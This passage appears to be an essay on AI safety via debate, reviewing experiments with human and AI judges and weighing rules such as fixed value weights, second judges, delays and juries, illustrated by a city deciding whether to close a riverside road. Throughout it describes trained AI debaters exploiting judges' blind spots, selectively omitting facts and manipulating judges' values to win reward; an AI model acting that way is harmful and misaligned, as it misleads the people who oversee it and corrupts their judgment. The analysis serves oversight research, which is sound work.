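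Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who heard a debate. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. But the debate group had more room to improve, since it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the two groups finished only about nine points apart. The evidence that debate helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps much more than an adviser does.

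The researchers also reanalysed their data by combining people's answers into group votes. When confident people's votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for any method they tried with people.

AI judges gained little from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. The instructions may partly explain this result, because they required the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if it heard good enough reasons.

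People with opposed views can benefit from the same debates. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about subjects such as masks. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, to 71.1% and 69.0%. A single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time made the sceptics somewhat more accurate but reduced the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, but in only 8.6% of debates.

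Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges role-play the participants, and tested climate claims on AI judges alone. In the COVID-19 debates, the role-playing judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the judge's views doesn't seem to have helped debaters on the wrong side overall, although these debaters had not trained against a judge.

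These experiments bear on values only by analogy. They show that people with firm prior views can still respond to good arguments, and that an opponent limits the damage a misleading speaker can do. But a sceptic who learns how well masks work has changed a belief, which the researchers could check against published science. They would have no similar way to score a judge who left the debate caring more about safety. Rhetoric can also sway verdicts even when there is an opponent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side argued, whether that side was right or wrong, shifted people's verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average.

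### Errors that do not cancel out

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on an assumption they call good human input. They expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training, as when one judge overestimates a detour and another underestimates it. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so the model learns to frighten judges if most of them overreact to whatever frightens them.

Buhl and colleagues would look for such mistakes by running trial debates on questions with known answers, in fields like mathematics. In other fields they would look for signs of known biases, though this would miss any bias nobody has identified. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

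It is also unclear what counts as a mistake when values are involved. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists moral blind spots among possible systematic errors, yet it assumes that every output to be judged has a quality that someone could in theory discover. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate obstacles to supervising AI. This separation seems right, because a judge who thinks the detour takes an hour when it takes five minutes has made an error, but one who cares more about shopkeepers than her neighbour does may not have.

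In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who helped first propose AI debate, suggested a way to handle systematic errors without knowing where they are. Suppose a human judge answers at most 1% of questions wrongly. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to defeat it. Bob may mark up to 1% of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument survives every set of replacements Bob could make. She can't win by relying on the judge's errors, because Bob could mark exactly those questions and correct the answers.

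Irving explains that the difficulty is deciding which questions the 1% refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer them towards the strange ones they get wrong. When a reader asked how anybody could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers, Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with.

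This rule would probably prevent any verdict on the riverside road. Alice could support a claim about injuries with answers to many separate questions about different junctions and years, too many for Bob to replace. But a claim that the city should close the road depends at some point on how safety compares with livelihoods, and Bob would only need to replace the answer to that one question. He could do the same if Alice argued for keeping the road open.

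Buhl and colleagues mention the simpler option of letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge. That might work for claims about very small probabilities, but for values, the debaters would first have to agree on which moral views are misjudgements, and that may be what they disagree about.

### Stating the weights before the debate

Because the model treats the judge's leaning as a weighted sum, the debate could leave values out altogether. Before it starts, the judge writes down how much weight she gives to safety, livelihoods and freedom. The debaters then argue only about how closing the road would affect each one, and the city calculates her leaning from her weights and her final estimates of those effects. This rule is an inference from the model, not an experimental result.

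It directly addresses the debater who mocks drivers until the judge's lasting weight on safety rises to 0.65. The city still uses 0.5, so the judge's leaning stays at −0.8 and the mockery doesn't help the debater. Talking about the cyclist until the judge forgets the shops wouldn't help either, because her attention no longer affects the weights.

But the debater can still mention the new car park and omit the traffic past the school, which puts the judge at +0.4, as it did without the rule. A separate debate about the facts would give the opponent more room to mention the traffic, but that helps only if the opponent knows about it. The rule could also make exploitation easier, because a debater that can read the judge's weights can calculate which omission would change the result. It would be safer to hide the weights until the debaters have finished.

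Debaters could also get around the rule by presenting an argument about values as one about facts. A debater that redefines freedom as walking without fear can still bring the judge to +0.8 without changing her weights. To prevent this, she would have to write down beforehand what she means by each value as well as how much it counts.

Changing her values can still work indirectly, since people tend to believe what suits them. If mockery makes her want the road closed, she may persuade herself that the shops will be fine, which is enough to bring her to +0.4 even with her old weights. The city could make this harder by having different people estimate the injuries, the lost trade and the delays, each hearing only the part of the debate about their estimate.

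The rule's biggest drawback is that it treats good and bad changes alike. A judge may come to care less about drivers' freedom because it conflicts with her support for a smoking ban. She has learned something about her own principles, but the city will ignore the change. If she comes to value the company that a widower finds at the bakery, the city will ignore that too, because the form has no line for it.

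### Asking a judge who has not changed

Asking people the debater hasn't influenced can show whether they would accept its methods. A debate rule could apply a stricter version of this test. The first judge would decide the case with whatever values she has at the end of the debate, and then a second judge, chosen because she weighs values as the first judge originally did, would decide the same case.

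The second judge should see only a list of the factual claims and the replies to them, because the mockery in the full debate might sway her too. If the first judge ends up at +0.65 and the second at −0.8, the difference suggests that something other than the facts changed the verdict.

One second opinion isn't enough, however. Suppose unmanipulated judges with matching weights still estimate the effects differently, and their leanings are normally distributed with a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. About 21% of these judges would close the road, and two picked at random would disagree about a third of the time. The city would need several second opinions to tell improper influence from ordinary disagreement.

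Adding more judges wouldn't help with selective disclosure. If the list mentions the car park but not the school, the added judges will tend to reach +0.4, as the first judge did, and their agreement will make an exploited verdict look sound.

The city must also decide what to do when the judges disagree. If it always sides with the original values, the rule is another way of fixing the weights. If a disagreement only prompts a review, the first judge's new values can still prevail, but the reviewers have to work out whether she acquired them fairly.

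### Telling the judge, then waiting

Researchers can test for a change in values by explaining to the judge how a debater influenced her and asking her to decide again. A debate rule could use the same test by basing the debaters' reward on her second decision. This rule is also an inference, but it is one of the few that address both failures. Learning about the school would take the judge from +0.4 to −1.1, and learning that the debater chose only rude drivers as examples might restore some of her concern for drivers.

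The losing debater could write the explanation, since it has the strongest reason to find omissions, but it also has a reason to call every good argument a trick. Suppose the judge has correctly learned that most customers come on foot, and her leaning is +0.4. If the loser makes her suspicious enough to revise the harm to the shops from −2 to −4, her leaning falls to −0.2, which reverses a sound verdict. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that asking the loser to be fair wouldn't solve this, because the critic in those experiments kept attacking correct solutions when told to confirm them. A neutral writer would be less likely to exaggerate, but might not know about the school.

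A simpler option is to delay the decision. UK AISI asks whether giving people more time to reflect would help or harm training, since they would then produce fewer judgments. It also cites work suggesting that people should decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, because extra time helps little with either. The question about the road is neither very easy nor very hard, so waiting a week might be worthwhile, if only to let temporary distractions wear off.

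But waiting won't reveal the school or undo contempt that lasts for six months. The judge should also have the transcript when she decides, so that she doesn't forget the good arguments along with the distractions.

Delaying verdicts would not require people to wait a week after every debate. Developers expect a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most debates, so they could collect delayed verdicts on a sample of debates and train the model on those. The model would then reward arguments that still persuade people a week later.

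### Juries

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes debate-by-jury as a partial remedy for debaters that steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. A debater that trains against one person can learn her peculiarities, such as a fondness for the street where she grew up, but it would gain less from mentioning that street to a jury of people who grew up in different places. According to Voudouris, juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify biases that the jurors share.

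Suppose each of eleven jurors has a 40% chance of being wrong and they err independently. The chance that the majority is wrong is then only about 25%. But if a shared bias raises each juror's chance of being wrong to 60%, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than any single juror. If most people in the city care less about injuries to immigrants, a larger jury will be more likely to reach a prejudiced verdict.

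AI juries are especially likely to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges it tested provided only as much independent evidence as about 3.5 judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that were all copies of the same Qwen3 model. A common formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

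n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.95, this gives about 1.05, so the other nine add almost nothing. Using models from different developers may help, but the same paper found that it did not make their errors independent.

Letting judges discuss the debate with each other has mixed effects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discussion after the debate left groups of people about as accurate as before, at roughly 62%. Panels of seven different AI judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but panels of seven copies of one model didn't improve. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority, which looks more like conformity than learning.

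Weighting votes by confidence worked best for human judges in that research, but it is hard to justify for questions of value. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy on factual questions, where keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. But a juror who is certain that drivers are selfish may be certain because a debater mocked drivers well. Confidence weighting would then give the most weight to the jurors whom the mockery had influenced most.

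A jury's verdict can also depend on who is chosen, because jurors may disagree about how much safety counts even when nobody has made a mistake. Using new jurors for each case, as courts do, would stop changes in one judge's values from building up over many debates, but debaters could still manipulate each new jury with their speeches.

### The rules applied to the riverside road

The table applies each rule to two speeches for closure. One omits the traffic past the school and puts the judge at +0.4. The other mocks drivers until it lastingly changes her weights, which puts her at +0.65. The last column shows what happens if a fair argument changes her weights by the same amount.

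| Rule | Exploitation: omits the school | Illegitimate value change: mocks drivers | Fair change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| State weights beforehand and debate only facts | Fails, still +0.4 | Works, stays at −0.8 | Blocked |
| Ask judges with the original values | Fails, they also reach +0.4 | Detects it, +0.65 against −0.8 | Flagged as well |
| Tell the judge how they argued and ask again | Works if the writer knows about the school, −1.1 | Works unless she has come to approve of the mockery | Allowed, but suspicion may undo it |
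| Delay the verdict | Fails, still +0.4 | Works only if the contempt fades | Allowed if it lasts |
| Use a jury | Fails unless a juror knows about the school | Helps only if most jurors resist the mockery | Allowed if it persuades a majority |
| Let the opponent replace some answers | Prevents closure | Prevents closure | Blocked |

A delay and an explanation protect a judge better together than either does alone, because the delay removes temporary distractions and the explanation can then supply missing facts. But no combination of rules helps with a fact that nobody involved knows. And every rule that reliably stops the mockery also blocks or flags the fair argument, because it responds to the change in her weights regardless of what caused it.

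### Whether to fix the judge's values

Fixing the weights in advance stops debaters from manipulating the judge's values, but not from exploiting them. It also prevents legitimate moral learning, and that loss is one of the two risks Ammann described. Debate designers have to decide whether the protection is worth it.

The best argument for accepting it is that a debate is a bad place to learn what to value. The debater may know far more than the judge, can try thousands of approaches in training, and earns the same reward for corrupting her values as for improving them. The judge may be unable to tell corruption from improvement, since both can feel like finally seeing the point. If most of the changes a trained debater causes are bad, and the good ones matter no more than the bad ones, blocking all changes is better than allowing them all.

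The loss can also be temporary, because between debates the judge can talk to residents, shopkeepers and drivers who aren't competing for her vote, and then state new weights. A manipulated verdict is harder to correct once a model has been trained on it. And if the judge is deciding on the city's behalf, it is not obvious that a debater should be able to change the city's priorities by persuading one person.

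Those who won't accept this drawback can reply that the judge's opening values are not a neutral starting point. Suppose closing the road would improve safety on the riverside by +6 but send traffic through a district where many immigrants live, lowering safety there by 5 if she counted everyone's injuries equally. She counts immigrants' injuries at two-fifths, so she subtracts only 2 and gets an overall safety gain of +4. With the harm to the shops at −2, her leaning is +0.4 and she closes the road. If she counted the injuries equally, the gain would be +1 and her leaning −1.1. Under the rule, the opponent may tell her how many people would be hurt but may not argue that they matter as much as anyone else. She may come to see that they do before the next debate, but the traffic will already have been diverted through their district.

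The rule also conflicts with the purpose of using debate for these questions. Irving and Askell wanted the answer people would give after thinking carefully, and careful thought can change what people value. A model trained on fixed weights learns to serve the values people had before thinking carefully. If the way the form asked for those weights partly shaped them, as Slovic's experiments suggest it might have, the rule doesn't even preserve values the judge already held.

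The case for fixing the weights seems stronger for training the debaters than for deciding about the road. The city could reward the debaters according to the weights the judge stated beforehand, but let her decide about the road later, using the values she holds then, after she has learned how they argued. A debater would have much less to gain from changing her values, and she would still be free to change her mind.

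But under this compromise, the debaters would have no more reason to improve her values than to corrupt them, so most of her moral learning would have to come from other people. They would also still earn reward for exploiting the values she started with, including her disregard for injuries to immigrants. The city would have to deal with that prejudice itself, for instance by requiring, before the debate begins, that every injury count equally.
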